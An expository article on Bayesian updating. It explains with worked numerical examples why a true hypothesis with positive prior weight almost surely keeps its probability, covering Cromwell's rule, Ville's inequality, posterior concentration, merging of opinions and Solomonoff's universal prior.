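# Why a true hypothesis keeps its probability under Bayesian updating, and when that is not enough

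## What it means to update on hypotheses about an environment

Bayesian updating is a method for revising probabilities as data come in. A learner starts with a list of candidate descriptions of whatever produces its observations and gives each one a probability. After every observation, it uses a fixed rule to shift probability towards the descriptions that made the observation likely and away from the rest. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman who died in 1761. According to Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), his friend Richard Price published Bayes's essay on the subject two years later, but the method became widely accepted only through the apparently independent work of Pierre-Simon Laplace.

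Suppose that one description on the list is true, but the learner does not know which one. Other descriptions may fit the data better for a while, but updating will almost surely not drive the probability of the true description to zero, provided that the learner gave it some positive probability at the start, however small. People easily mistake this result for stronger ones, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

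The environment is whatever produces the learner's observations, such as a coin, a market or an opponent in a game. It may work partly by chance, and it may respond to what the learner does. A hypothesis is a complete rule giving the probability of every possible sequence of observations (given the learner's actions, if it takes any). Rathmanner and Hutter give two simple examples. For a fair coin, the rule gives heads a probability of one half after every history of tosses. For a deck of cards in a known order, it gives probability 1 to the card that comes next and 0 to every other card, so its probabilities change with each card the learner turns over. Neither rule has to describe a mechanism. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) therefore treats environments, models and hypotheses as the same objects. It still helps to call the thing in the world the environment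 and the learner's description of it a hypothesis. A hypothesis is true when its probabilities match those with which the environment produces observations.

### Bayes's rule on a small example

For example, a learner might have three hypotheses about a machine that prints 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. The "always 1" hypothesis is that every digit is a 1. The "fair" hypothesis is that each digit is a 1 with probability 1/2, and the "three-quarters" hypothesis is that each digit is a 1 with probability 3/4. Under the last two hypotheses, these probabilities stay the same whatever digits came before.

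The prior weight of a hypothesis is the probability the learner gives it before any data. Let the learner put 0.5 on "always 1", 0.4 on "fair" and only 0.1 on "three-quarters". The machine now prints 1, 1, 1. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the data the learner has actually seen, which here is 1 for "always 1", 1/8 for "fair" and 27/64 (about 0.42) for "three-quarters". The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after the data, and Bayes's rule supplies it:

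posterior = prior weight × likelihood ÷ the mixture's probability of the data

The mixture is the average of all the hypotheses' probabilities, in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to its weight. For three ones it comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.422, or about 0.592. Dividing by this number makes the posteriors add up to one. In symbols, write w(h) for the prior weight of hypothesis h, h(x) for the probability that h gives to data x, and m(x) for the mixture's probability of x. Then

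w(h | x) = w(h) × h(x) ÷ m(x), where m(x) is the sum of w(g) × g(x) over every hypothesis g on the list.

If the fourth digit is a 0, the same arithmetic on all four digits gives the last column below.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Posterior after 1, 1, 1 | Posterior after 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.844 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.703 |
| Three-quarters | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.297 |

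The learner can also update after each digit by multiplying each hypothesis's current weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the digit, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). The result is the same as processing all the data at once.

The mixture is also the learner's own forecast, so the learner can make a forecast without choosing a hypothesis. Before any data, the learner gives a 1 on the next digit a probability of 0.775, which is the average of 1, 1/2 and 3/4 under the prior weights. The posteriors then replace the priors as weights, and the forecast rises to 0.940 after three ones and drops to 0.574 after the 0.

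Suppose "three-quarters" is the true hypothesis. Its probability fell from 0.1 to 0.071 over the first three digits, because "always 1" had given those digits a higher probability. A true hypothesis can therefore lose probability, and over a short run of data it often will. The important questions are how far its probability can fall and whether it can recover.

### Falsified rivals and outweighed ones

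"Always 1" and "fair" lose to the truth in different ways. The single 0 falsified "always 1" outright. That hypothesis had given the data a probability of zero, so its posterior became exactly zero, and no later run of ones can restore it. In Sterkenburg's account such a predictor simply drops out of the mixture. (If every hypothesis on the list gave the data zero probability, the mixture would too, and Bayes's rule would ask the learner to divide by zero. A list with at least one hypothesis that never rules anything out avoids this.)

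No finite sequence of digits can falsify "fair", since it gives every such sequence some probability. The true hypothesis can only become more probable than "fair". When we compare the posteriors of two hypotheses, the mixture's probability cancels, so their ratio equals the ratio of the prior weights times the ratio of the likelihoods. If 100 digits contain 75 ones and 25 zeros, the likelihood of "three-quarters" is about 480,000 times that of "fair". The prior weights favoured "fair" by four to one, so "three-quarters" is now ahead by about 120,000 to one. "Fair" has very little probability left, but if the next 82 digits split evenly, it would be more probable than "three-quarters" again.

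According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, it is central to Bayesian logic that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The true hypothesis may give quite a low probability to any long stretch of data. In the example, a specific sequence of 100 digits is very improbable on every hypothesis, including the true one. The true hypothesis gains probability because its rivals make the data even less probable.

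A hypothesis often falls to zero probability only because the learner stated it without allowing for errors. If the learner had allowed the "always 1" machine to misprint one digit in a thousand, the 0 would have cut that hypothesis's probability to about 1.4 per cent instead of zero.

### Why a weight of zero never recovers

Suppose the machine alternates, printing 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and the learner gave the alternating hypothesis a prior weight of zero. That hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible, after any number of digits, but Bayes's rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior weight, so the product is always zero. Each further pair of digits favours "fair" over "three-quarters" by four to three, so the learner grows more certain that the digits are random, and its forecast settles at one half even though the sequence is completely predictable.

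If the learner had moved one millionth of its prior probability from "fair" to the alternating hypothesis, that hypothesis would have about 72 per cent of the posterior probability after twenty digits and more than 99.9 per cent after thirty. Raising the prior from zero to a millionth therefore matters far more than raising it from a millionth to a half.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice that nothing should be given a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone shows it to be false or true. According to *Cromwell's Law*, a page from the University of Cambridge's Understanding Uncertainty programme, the name comes from Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the Church of Scotland, which asked its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was that a person should leave perhaps one chance in a million that the moon is made of green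 cheese, since otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change that person's mind.

Evidence cannot change a probability of 1 any more than it can change a probability of 0, because a probability of 1 leaves nothing for the alternatives. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) describes someone who is certain that Jupiter has no moons. This person may never look through a telescope, or may look and dismiss the bright spots as optical illusions. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point using log odds. Each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a finite amount, but probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to infinite log odds, so no finite amount of evidence can move a belief to or from certainty.

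The rule makes an exception for logic because the axioms of probability give probability 1 to whatever follows logically from the evidence. A coherent learner therefore cannot have even a little doubt that 2 + 2 equals 4. Arbital notes that some people would extend the rule to logical facts anyway. Their motive is understandable, since people do make mistakes in arithmetic, but a learner who followed the extended rule would need a different theory of probability.

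Cromwell's rule applies to learners who update by Bayes's rule, and it may describe people badly. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, report two simple experiments in which participants' judgements seemed to move in ways that the rule forbids, and they model the results with the probability theory of quantum mechanics. Their findings concern human psychology and don't change the fact that a Bayesian learner who gives a hypothesis zero probability will keep it at zero, since zero times any likelihood is zero.

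A learner also cannot give a positive prior weight to every hypothesis it might think of. Prior weights have to sum to one, so at most ten hypotheses can have a weight of a tenth or more, at most a thousand can have a weight of a thousandth or more, and so on. The hypotheses with positive weight can therefore always be listed and numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the candidates form a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin, nearly all of them must get a prior weight of exactly zero, and the learner has to spread its probability over ranges of them.

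### The grain of truth

The learner needs to give the true environment positive prior weight. This is called the grain of truth condition. The phrase comes from game theory, where Kalai and Lehrer, in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, apply it to players whose beliefs give positive probability to the strategy their opponent chose. Machine learning researchers usually call the same condition realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that realizability is mostly a convenient technical assumption, while a grain of truth is technically difficult to secure in games.

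In the running example, the grain-of-truth condition holds if the machine follows the three-quarters hypothesis, and fails if the machine alternates while the alternating hypothesis has weight zero. The learner can't tell from Bayes's rule which case it is in, because the posteriors add up to one either way, and even in the alternating case one of them approaches certainty. Sterkenburg describes the prior as an expression of the learner's inductive assumptions, which on the standard Bayesian view nobody can justify in any absolute sense. The grain of truth is one such assumption. Whether it holds depends on both the prior and the world, so the learner can't determine this from the prior alone.

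The condition also requires a hypothesis to be a full probability rule. "Every digit in an even position is 0" does not qualify, because it doesn't specify the digits in odd positions. Those might be all ones, the tosses of a fair coin, or anything else. The data 1, 0, 1, 0 could therefore have any probability from 0 to 1, depending on the rule for the odd positions. The statement describes a family of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter call such statements partial hypotheses and warn that they have no single likelihood to use in Bayes's rule.

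A learner can still assign the statement a probability by adding up the posteriors of the hypotheses on its list for which the statement holds. That sum may approach one even if the learner gives no weight to the rule that governs the odd digits, in which case the learner is right about the pattern but has no grain of truth. Some forecasting methods take the family itself as the basic object. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents the family as a set of probability rules and constructs forecasts that approach the set whenever the true environment belongs to it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies the same kind of partial model, such as the rule that every even digit repeats the one before it.

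### Three claims about the long run

A learner whose prior contains a grain of truth might hope for three things as data accumulate. Retention means that the posterior on the true hypothesis stays above some positive number forever, so misleading data would never push the truth beyond recovery. Concentration means that the posterior on the truth, or on any small neighbourhood of it, tends to one, so the learner would find out which environment it is in. Merging means that the learner's forecasts come to agree with the true probabilities, so it would eventually predict as well as someone who knew the environment from the start.

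All three hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1 under the true environment. The three-quarters machine could in principle print ones forever, and then the posterior probability of "always 1" would tend to 1 and that of the true hypothesis would tend to 0. But the probability of n ones in a row is (3/4)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the probability of printing ones forever is 0.

Statisticians call concentration "posterior consistency". An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that as evidence accumulates, the posteriors of false hypotheses will very probably approach 0, and that of a true one may approach 1. For merging, Sterkenburg cites a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which covers any mixture over a list of hypotheses that includes the truth with positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*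 (2025) states a version for agents that act as well as observe, in which their forecasts converge to the true distribution over what they will perceive. An agent with good forecasts can still make poor decisions, because it may never try the action that would have served it best.

A true hypothesis can keep its probability, and the learner can forecast correctly, without the learner ever finding out which hypothesis is true. Suppose a second machine produces every digit by tossing a fair coin, and the learner has two hypotheses with a prior weight of one half each. One is the truth. The other gives the first digit a probability of 3/4 of being a 1 and treats every later digit as a fair toss. If the first digit is a 1, the posterior on the truth falls to 0.4; if it is a 0, the posterior rises to two thirds. It then stays at that value, because the two hypotheses agree about every later digit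 and no further data can separate them. For the same reason, the learner's forecasts are exactly right from the second digit on.

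## A countable list of hypotheses: the proof that the true one keeps its probability

The proof is easiest when the true hypothesis is deterministic. Suppose a learner has a finite or infinite list of hypotheses, including the true one, and gives each a positive prior weight. The true hypothesis gives probability 1 to every observation that actually arrives, so its likelihood is 1 after any amount of data. Its posterior is therefore its prior weight divided by the overall probability of the data, which is the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give the data, weighted by their priors. This overall probability can't rise as more data arrive, because a sequence is never more probable than its initial segment. The posterior of the true hypothesis therefore never falls.

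Such a learner can also make only a limited number of mistakes, because no probability can exceed 1. Suppose it always predicts the observation with the highest probability under its mixture. When a prediction is wrong, the mixture must have given the actual observation a probability of at most one half, so Bayes's rule at least doubles the posterior on the truth. Leike (2016) uses this argument in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* to show that the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of one over the truth's prior weight. If that weight is 0.01, the learner can make at most six mistakes, because a seventh doubling would raise the posterior above 1.

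### A fair coin with a low prior weight

When outcomes are random, the true hypothesis can lose probability. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner gives prior probability 0.1 to "fair", 0.6 to "70%" (each toss lands heads with probability 0.7), and 0.3 to "always heads". The coin then lands heads, heads, tails.

| Tosses so far | Fair (true) | 70% heads | Always heads | Forecast of heads on the next toss |
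|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.770 |
| Heads | 0.065 | 0.545 | 0.390 | 0.804 |
| Heads, heads | 0.040 | 0.475 | 0.485 | 0.837 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.124 | 0.876 | 0 | 0.675 |

Both false hypotheses give heads a higher probability than "fair" does, so two heads lower the probability of "fair" from 0.10 to 0.040. The tail then rules out "always heads", which held almost half of the probability, and "fair" rises to 0.124, slightly above its prior. Most of the probability that "always heads" held goes to "70%", the other false hypothesis.

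A longer run of heads would have lowered the posterior on the true hypothesis further. Six heads in a row would lower it to 0.0042, and a fair coin produces such a run one time in 64. The proof that the true hypothesis keeps its probability limits how probable such falls are.

### The reciprocal of the posterior does not grow on average

The proof works with the reciprocal of the posterior on the truth, R = 1 ÷ posterior. R starts at one over the prior weight, and it becomes large when the truth is losing probability. Write x for the data so far and a for the next observation. Let t(a | x) be the true hypothesis's probability for a after x, and m(a | x) the mixture's. Bayes's rule multiplies the posterior on the truth by t(a | x) ÷ m(a | x), so it multiplies R by the same fraction upside down:

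new R = old R × m(a | x) ÷ t(a | x)

The next step is to average the new R over the possible next observations. The environment produces them with the truth's probabilities, so each value of the new R counts with weight t(a | x):

expected new R = sum of t(a | x) × old R × m(a | x) ÷ t(a | x)

The sum runs over the observations that have positive probability under the truth, since the others never happen. The two factors t(a | x) cancel, which leaves

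expected new R = old R × sum of m(a | x)

The mixture's probabilities for all possible observations add up to 1, so its probabilities for some of them add up to at most 1. The expected new R is therefore at most the old R, whatever the data so far. Probabilists call a random quantity with this property a supermartingale, and a martingale if the expected next value equals the present one. The next step also uses the fact that R is never negative.

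In the coin example, R starts at 10. A head raises it to 15.4 and a tail lowers it to 4.6. The coin is fair, so the average of R after the toss is exactly 10. The average would fall if an outcome had zero probability under the true hypothesis but positive probability under a rival. For instance, if "always heads" were true, the first toss would be certain to lower its R from 3.33 to 2.57.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give this proof as a step towards bounds on the probability that an AI system's action causes harm. The proof requires only that the truth has positive prior weight, since otherwise R would start at infinity. The observations need not be independent, and the rivals enter only through the mixture, so their number and their similarity to the truth don't matter.

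### Ville's inequality and the floor under the posterior

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that if a non-negative supermartingale starts at R₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most R₀ ÷ c. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding £20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could expect to profit from fair bets by stopping at £20. Bengio and colleagues explain the inequality in a similar way, treating R as the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding.

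For the posterior on the truth, R₀ is one over the prior weight. Choose a small probability d and let c be R₀ ÷ d. R reaches this level exactly when the posterior has fallen to d times the prior weight, so Ville's inequality gives the following result:

with probability at least 1 − d, the posterior on the truth never falls below d × its prior weight

If the prior weight is 0.01 and d is 0.05, the floor is 0.0005, and the posterior on the truth has at least a 95 per cent probability of never falling below it.

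*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2018) includes a short proof of the inequality for this case. After data x, the posterior on the truth is its prior weight times t(x) ÷ m(x), so it is at most d times the prior weight when m(x) ÷ t(x) is at least 1/d. The proof uses the set of all finite sequences at which m(x) ÷ t(x) first reaches 1/d. No sequence in the set is a continuation of another, so at most one of them can occur, and the mixture's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. The truth's probability for each of these sequences is at most d times the mixture's, so the truth's probabilities for them add up to at most d, which proves the inequality.

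Andrei Markov's more familiar inequality gives a limit of d for the chance that the posterior is below the floor at one chosen time, such as after the hundredth toss. Ville's result is stronger because it gives the same limit for the chance that the posterior ever falls below the floor. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes Ville's result as a generalization of Markov's.

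Retention follows. If the posterior on the truth sank towards zero, it would eventually fall below d times the prior weight for every positive d. For each d, the probability of falling that low is at most d, so the probability of sinking towards zero is smaller than any positive number and must be zero. The floor depends on the data, though. In the coin example, no fixed positive floor is guaranteed, because a long enough opening run of heads would take the posterior below any number chosen in advance.

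### With probability one, but not on every sequence

The proof averages over observations using the probabilities that the true hypothesis assigns to them, so it shows that this hypothesis keeps its probability with probability one, but not on every sequence. If a fair coin landed heads on exactly seven of every ten tosses forever, the posterior on "fair" would tend to zero, but the probability that a fair coin produces a sequence with this effect is zero.

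The guarantee covers whichever hypothesis is true. If the coin landed heads 70 per cent of the time, it would cover the "70%" hypothesis, and the posterior on "fair" would almost surely go to zero. The learner can't tell in advance which of its hypotheses the guarantee covers.

### Why nobody can raise the floor

Bengio and colleagues show with an example that the bound is tight, meaning no higher floor would be correct in general. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.01 and gives the first digit a 0.05 probability of being a 1. The only other hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.99 and predicts a 1 with certainty. Both treat every later digit as a fair coin toss.

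With probability 0.05 the first digit is a 1, and the posterior on the truth drops to 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.99), or about 0.000505. It then stays there, because the hypotheses agree about all later digits. So the posterior ends up within about one per cent of the floor, d times the prior weight, as often as Ville's inequality allows. A smaller prior weight would make this percentage gap even smaller.

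In most problems the bound is slightly loose. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville's inequality can hold with exact equality when a process moves continuously, as in certain models based on Brownian motion. When data arrive one observation at a time, the process jumps and may pass the threshold without landing on it. In the coin example, the ratio of the mixture's probability to the truth's jumps from about 12.9 after five heads to 23.8 after six, skipping the threshold of 20 that corresponds to d = 0.05. The same survey calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice and says that researchers often treat this overshoot as minor.

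### The same inequality in statistics

Statisticians use the floor to decide which hypotheses to keep. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes a method that compares each hypothesis's posterior with its prior and excludes the hypothesis while the posterior is at or below a chosen fraction of the prior. If the fraction is 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the set of remaining hypotheses contains the true one at every moment. Such a series of sets is called a confidence sequence.

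One of their examples is an urn with 650 green balls and 350 red ones. The statistician knows there are 1,000 balls but not how many are green, and draws them one at a time without replacement. In their simulation, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the urn held more green balls than red. The statistician can check the result after every draw and stop at any point, because the guarantee holds for all the draws simultaneously. With an ordinary confidence interval, checking repeatedly and stopping at a convenient moment would make the stated confidence misleading.

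The method also shows that the floor doesn't depend on anyone believing the prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat the number of green balls as fixed and use the prior only as a tool for calculation. Any prior that gives positive weight to every possible number works. A prior concentrated in the wrong place widens the sets, so the statistician needs more draws to reach a conclusion, but the 95 per cent guarantee still holds.

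Another version of the inequality concerns forecasting. A forecaster's log loss on an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a lower total means better forecasts. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) points out that, whatever method a forecaster uses, its total loss will typically be larger than that of someone who knows the truth. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the forecaster's total is ever lower by the natural logarithm of 20 (about 3) or more is at most 5 per cent. The paper traces the result to Ville in 1939, Abraham Wald in 1945 and Herbert Robbins in 1970. *SLICE* (2026) builds on it to construct confidence sequences for problems in which the likelihood ratios are unavailable.

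### The average posterior on the truth

The supermartingale also implies that the expected posterior on the truth is never below its prior weight. The average of positive numbers is at least one over the average of their reciprocals, so since the reciprocal of the posterior does not grow on average, the posterior cannot fall on average. In the coin example, the first toss takes the posterior on "fair" from 0.1 to either 0.065 or 0.217, which average 0.141.

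Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, illustrate the result with a die that is either fair or loaded. Alice gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that it is loaded, in which case a five comes up with probability 1/5 and each other number with probability 4/25. Suppose the die is loaded. There is an 80 per cent chance that the first throw is not a five, which would lower her probability for the truth to about 0.096. A five would raise it to about 0.118. Her probability is much more likely to fall than to rise, but its expected value after the throw is 0.10064, slightly above the prior.

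Francetich and Kreps asked a substantial number of colleagues in economics and statistics whether they knew this result, and none claimed to. Francetich and Kreps found that it follows quickly from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1965 and attributed to Alan Turing. The theorem also shows that the expected logarithm of the posterior on the truth never falls. They use the logarithm to derive their own bound, but it is much weaker than the bound from the reciprocal. With a prior weight of 0.01, their bound allows up to a 61 per cent chance that the posterior is below 0.0005 at a given time. The bound from the reciprocal allows at most a 5 per cent chance that the posterior is ever below 0.0005.

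False hypotheses can also gain probability on average, at least for a while. After one toss of the fair coin, the expected posterior on "70%" rises from 0.6 to 0.664, because "always heads" loses enough for both of the other hypotheses to gain. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, point out that this can't happen with only two hypotheses, since any expected gain for the true hypothesis is then an expected loss for the false one. With more hypotheses, they show that the expected posterior on a false one can rise and fall many times, even when the data are coin tosses. A hypothesis that has been gaining probability is therefore not necessarily true, even if it was expected to gain.

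### When the truth ends up with nearly all the probability

Concentration needs more than retention does, because the data have to keep separating the true hypothesis from its rivals. The simplest case is independent and identically distributed observations, such as repeated tosses of one coin, where every observation has the same probabilities regardless of what came before.

The log-odds of "fair" against "70%" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their posteriors. Each head subtracts 0.336 from the log-odds, because heads are more probable under "70%", and each tail adds 0.511. A fair coin produces heads and tails equally often, so the log-odds grow by an average of 0.087 per toss.

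This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the rival from the truth. In general, it is the expected value under the truth of log(t(a) ÷ h(a)), where t(a) and h(a) are the probabilities that the truth and the rival give to observation a. It is positive if the two hypotheses give different probabilities to some observation, and zero otherwise. By the law of large numbers, the average gain per observation almost surely tends to the divergence. If the divergence is positive, the log-odds therefore grow without limit and the rival's posterior tends to zero.

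The divergence also gives an estimate of how long this takes. "Fair" starts with odds of 1 to 6 against "70%", which is a log-odds of −1.79. It gains an average of 0.087 per toss, so the odds should be even after about 21 tosses. Runs vary widely because each toss moves the log-odds by several times the average gain. After 100 tosses the odds typically favour "fair" by about 1,000 to 1, but "70%" would still be ahead if 59 or more of those tosses were heads, which happens about 4 per cent of the time with a fair coin. "Always heads" is much easier to rule out, since its divergence is infinite and a single tail falsifies it.

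If the list is finite and every rival's posterior tends to zero, the posterior on the truth must tend to one. An infinite list also needs Ville's inequality, because each rival's posterior could tend to zero while the rivals together still held a lot of probability. Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.01, and all the hypotheses beyond some point on the list have a combined prior weight of one in a million. Their combined odds against the truth start at 1 to 10,000. Together these hypotheses form a mixture, and the probability it gives the data, divided by the probability the truth gives the data, is another non-negative supermartingale. The chance that their odds ever grow a thousandfold, to 1 to 10, is therefore at most one in a thousand. Cutting the list further along makes both the odds and the chance arbitrarily small, and the law of large numbers shows that the posteriors of the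 finitely many rivals before the cut tend to zero.

Leonard Savage proved a version of this result for a finite list in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Bengio and colleagues state it for any countable list of distinct hypotheses, as a consequence of a more general theorem by Joseph Doob. They add that from some point on, the true hypothesis almost surely has the highest posterior on the list. The hypotheses have to be distinct because if the same probability rule appears twice under different names, the two entries keep the ratio of their prior weights forever.

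### Rivals that never disappear

If the observations are not identically distributed, a false hypothesis can keep some probability forever, as the rival does in the tight-floor example. That rival is wrong only about the first digit, yet one time in twenty the learner permanently gives it more than 99.9 per cent of the probability.

A rival can survive even if it gives the wrong probability for every observation. Suppose a coin is fair, and a "fading bias" hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/2 + 1/(4n) on toss n, which is 3/4 on the first toss, 5/8 on the second and 7/12 on the third. Its errors shrink so quickly that the whole infinite sequence contains only a limited amount of evidence against it. The divergences for all the tosses add up to about 0.226. If the learner starts with even odds between the two hypotheses, that average gain in the log-odds corresponds to odds of only about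 1.25 to 1 in favour of the truth.

The rival survives only if its bias fades quickly. If its probability of heads is 1/2 + 1/(4√n) instead, the divergences add up to infinity and its posterior almost surely tends to zero, but very slowly. Over the first million tosses, the expected gain in log-odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by only about six. By Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 criterion, for independent tosses whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the rival survives if the squared differences between its probabilities of heads and the true ones have a finite sum. Otherwise its posterior tends to zero.

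False hypotheses that keep some probability do little harm to the learner's forecasts. Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, proves that every hypothesis's posterior probability almost surely converges. If a false hypothesis's limit is above zero, the ratio of the probability it assigns to each new observation to the probability the true hypothesis assigns must tend to one. A false hypothesis can therefore keep some probability only if its forecasts eventually become nearly the same as those of the true one.

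### How the learner's forecasts merge with the truth

Because the true hypothesis keeps its probability, the mixture eventually forecasts well. The reciprocal of the truth's posterior probability is a non-negative supermartingale, so it almost surely converges to a finite limit, and the posterior therefore converges to a positive one. Each observation multiplies this posterior by the truth's probability for that observation divided by the mixture's. Since the posterior converges to a positive number, these factors must tend to one. The mixture therefore ends up giving almost the same probability as the truth to each observation that arrives, even if rival hypotheses survive and keep the posterior from concentrating on the truth.

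The 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins is much stronger, because it covers forecasts about the entire future. Suppose that every event with probability zero under the learner's mixture also has probability zero under the truth, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1 under the truth, the largest difference between the two sets of forecasts, over all events, tends to zero as the data accumulate. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes this as convergence in total variation, the name for that largest difference. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the two-sided version of absolute continuity as two people agreeing on which events are possible.

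A learner whose prior contains a grain of truth always satisfies the premise. The mixture's probability for an event A is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses' probabilities for it, and the true hypothesis contributes one term to that sum. No term is negative, so

m(A) ≥ prior weight of the truth × t(A)

This property is called dominance. If the prior weight is positive, t(A) is zero whenever m(A) is zero, so t is absolutely continuous with respect to m.

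The events in the theorem can depend on infinitely many future observations. Leike's example is a learner who wonders whether all ravens are black. The learner only ever sees a finite number of ravens, so the data can never prove the claim. But if the true hypothesis gives probability 1 to every raven being black, and the learner gave that hypothesis positive prior weight, then the learner's probability that all ravens are black almost surely tends to 1.

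It isn't enough for the learner to give positive probability to every finite sequence. A learner who is certain that a fair coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time still gives positive probability to every finite sequence of heads and tails. But this learner gives probability zero to half of the tosses landing heads in the long run, which has probability 1 under the truth. The premise of the theorem fails, and the learner forecasts heads with probability 0.7 forever.

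Merging can also happen without a grain of truth. Leike describes an environment in which each digit is a 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, after which every digit is a fair coin toss. Suppose the learner is certain from the start that every digit is a fair toss, so the true hypothesis has a prior weight of zero. Dominance fails too, because a long opening run of ones is far more probable under the truth than under the learner's hypothesis, and the ratio between them has no upper limit. But the first 0 almost surely arrives, and from then on the learner's forecasts are exactly right. The theorem requires only absolute continuity, which holds here, and a converse by Kalai and Lehrer, which Leike also presents, shows that this condition is close to necessary.

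The theorem does not give a rate at which the forecasts merge. For forecasts of the next observation, a result Ray Solomonoff published in 1978 limits the expected total error to at most the logarithm of one over the prior weight of the true hypothesis. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a betting version of merging that does not require either forecaster to be right. If the two forecasters' predictions fail to converge, someone betting against them can discredit at least one of them by winning an unlimited amount of money.

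## A prior over every computable environment

The results so far help a learner only if its list contains the true environment, so the list should be as long as possible. It cannot include everything, because only a countable list can give every entry a positive weight. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list of every hypothesis that a computer program can calculate.

A hypothesis is computable if some program can calculate the probability it gives to any finite sequence, to any desired accuracy. A biased coin, the digits of π and a weather simulation with random inputs all qualify. Every program is a finite string of bits, so one can number the programs in order of length. A learner can therefore give every computable hypothesis positive weight, even though there are infinitely many.

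### Weights from program lengths

Solomonoff's prior gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves the weight.

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a 10-bit program has weight 2^−10. If no complete program is the beginning of another, no series of tosses can produce two different programs, so the weights add up to at most one. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes the prior as combining two old principles. The learner keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data, as Epicurus recommended, but favours the simpler ones, as in Occam's razor.

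Solomonoff also defined the prior without listing any hypotheses. In this definition, M(x) is the probability that a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, produces output beginning with x when its input is a series of coin tosses. According to *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011), it is well known that this definition and the weighted mixture agree up to a constant factor.

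Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another. No general procedure can identify all of these programs in advance, so the list has to include them. After such a program stalls, its probabilities that the next digit is 0 and that it is 1 add up to less than one. A rule that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure, and M is one. The retention proof still works because it only requires the mixture's probabilities to add up to at most one.

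### The bound on total prediction error

Suppose the true environment is on the list with prior weight w. As before, t(a | x) and m(a | x) are the probabilities that the truth and the mixture give to observation a after data x. The squared error of a forecast is the sum of (t(a | x) − m(a | x))² over the possible next observations a. The bound is

expected total squared error ≤ ln(1/w)

where the total covers the whole infinite future. The derivation has three steps.

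The squared error of any forecast is at most its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For example, if a coin is fair and the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.7, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the divergence is 0.087.

The expected divergences over the first n forecasts add up to the expected value of ln(t(x) ÷ m(x)), where x is the first n observations. This is because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

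Finally, dominance means that m(x) is at least w × t(x), so t(x) ÷ m(x) is at most 1/w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/w). This bound doesn't depend on n, so it holds for the infinite total.

Solomonoff proved the bound in 1978 for sequences of 0s and 1s, and Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* states it for any finite set of symbols. Solomonoff's limit is half as large because he counts the error in the probability of one digit instead of both.

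If the shortest program for the true environment is 100 bits long, its weight is about 2^−100, or 8 × 10^−31. The natural logarithm of 2^100 is 69.3, so the expected total squared error is at most about 69. A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to this total, so the learner should expect to make at most about 3,500 such forecasts, however long it runs. Each additional bit in the program adds only 0.69 to the limit on total error.

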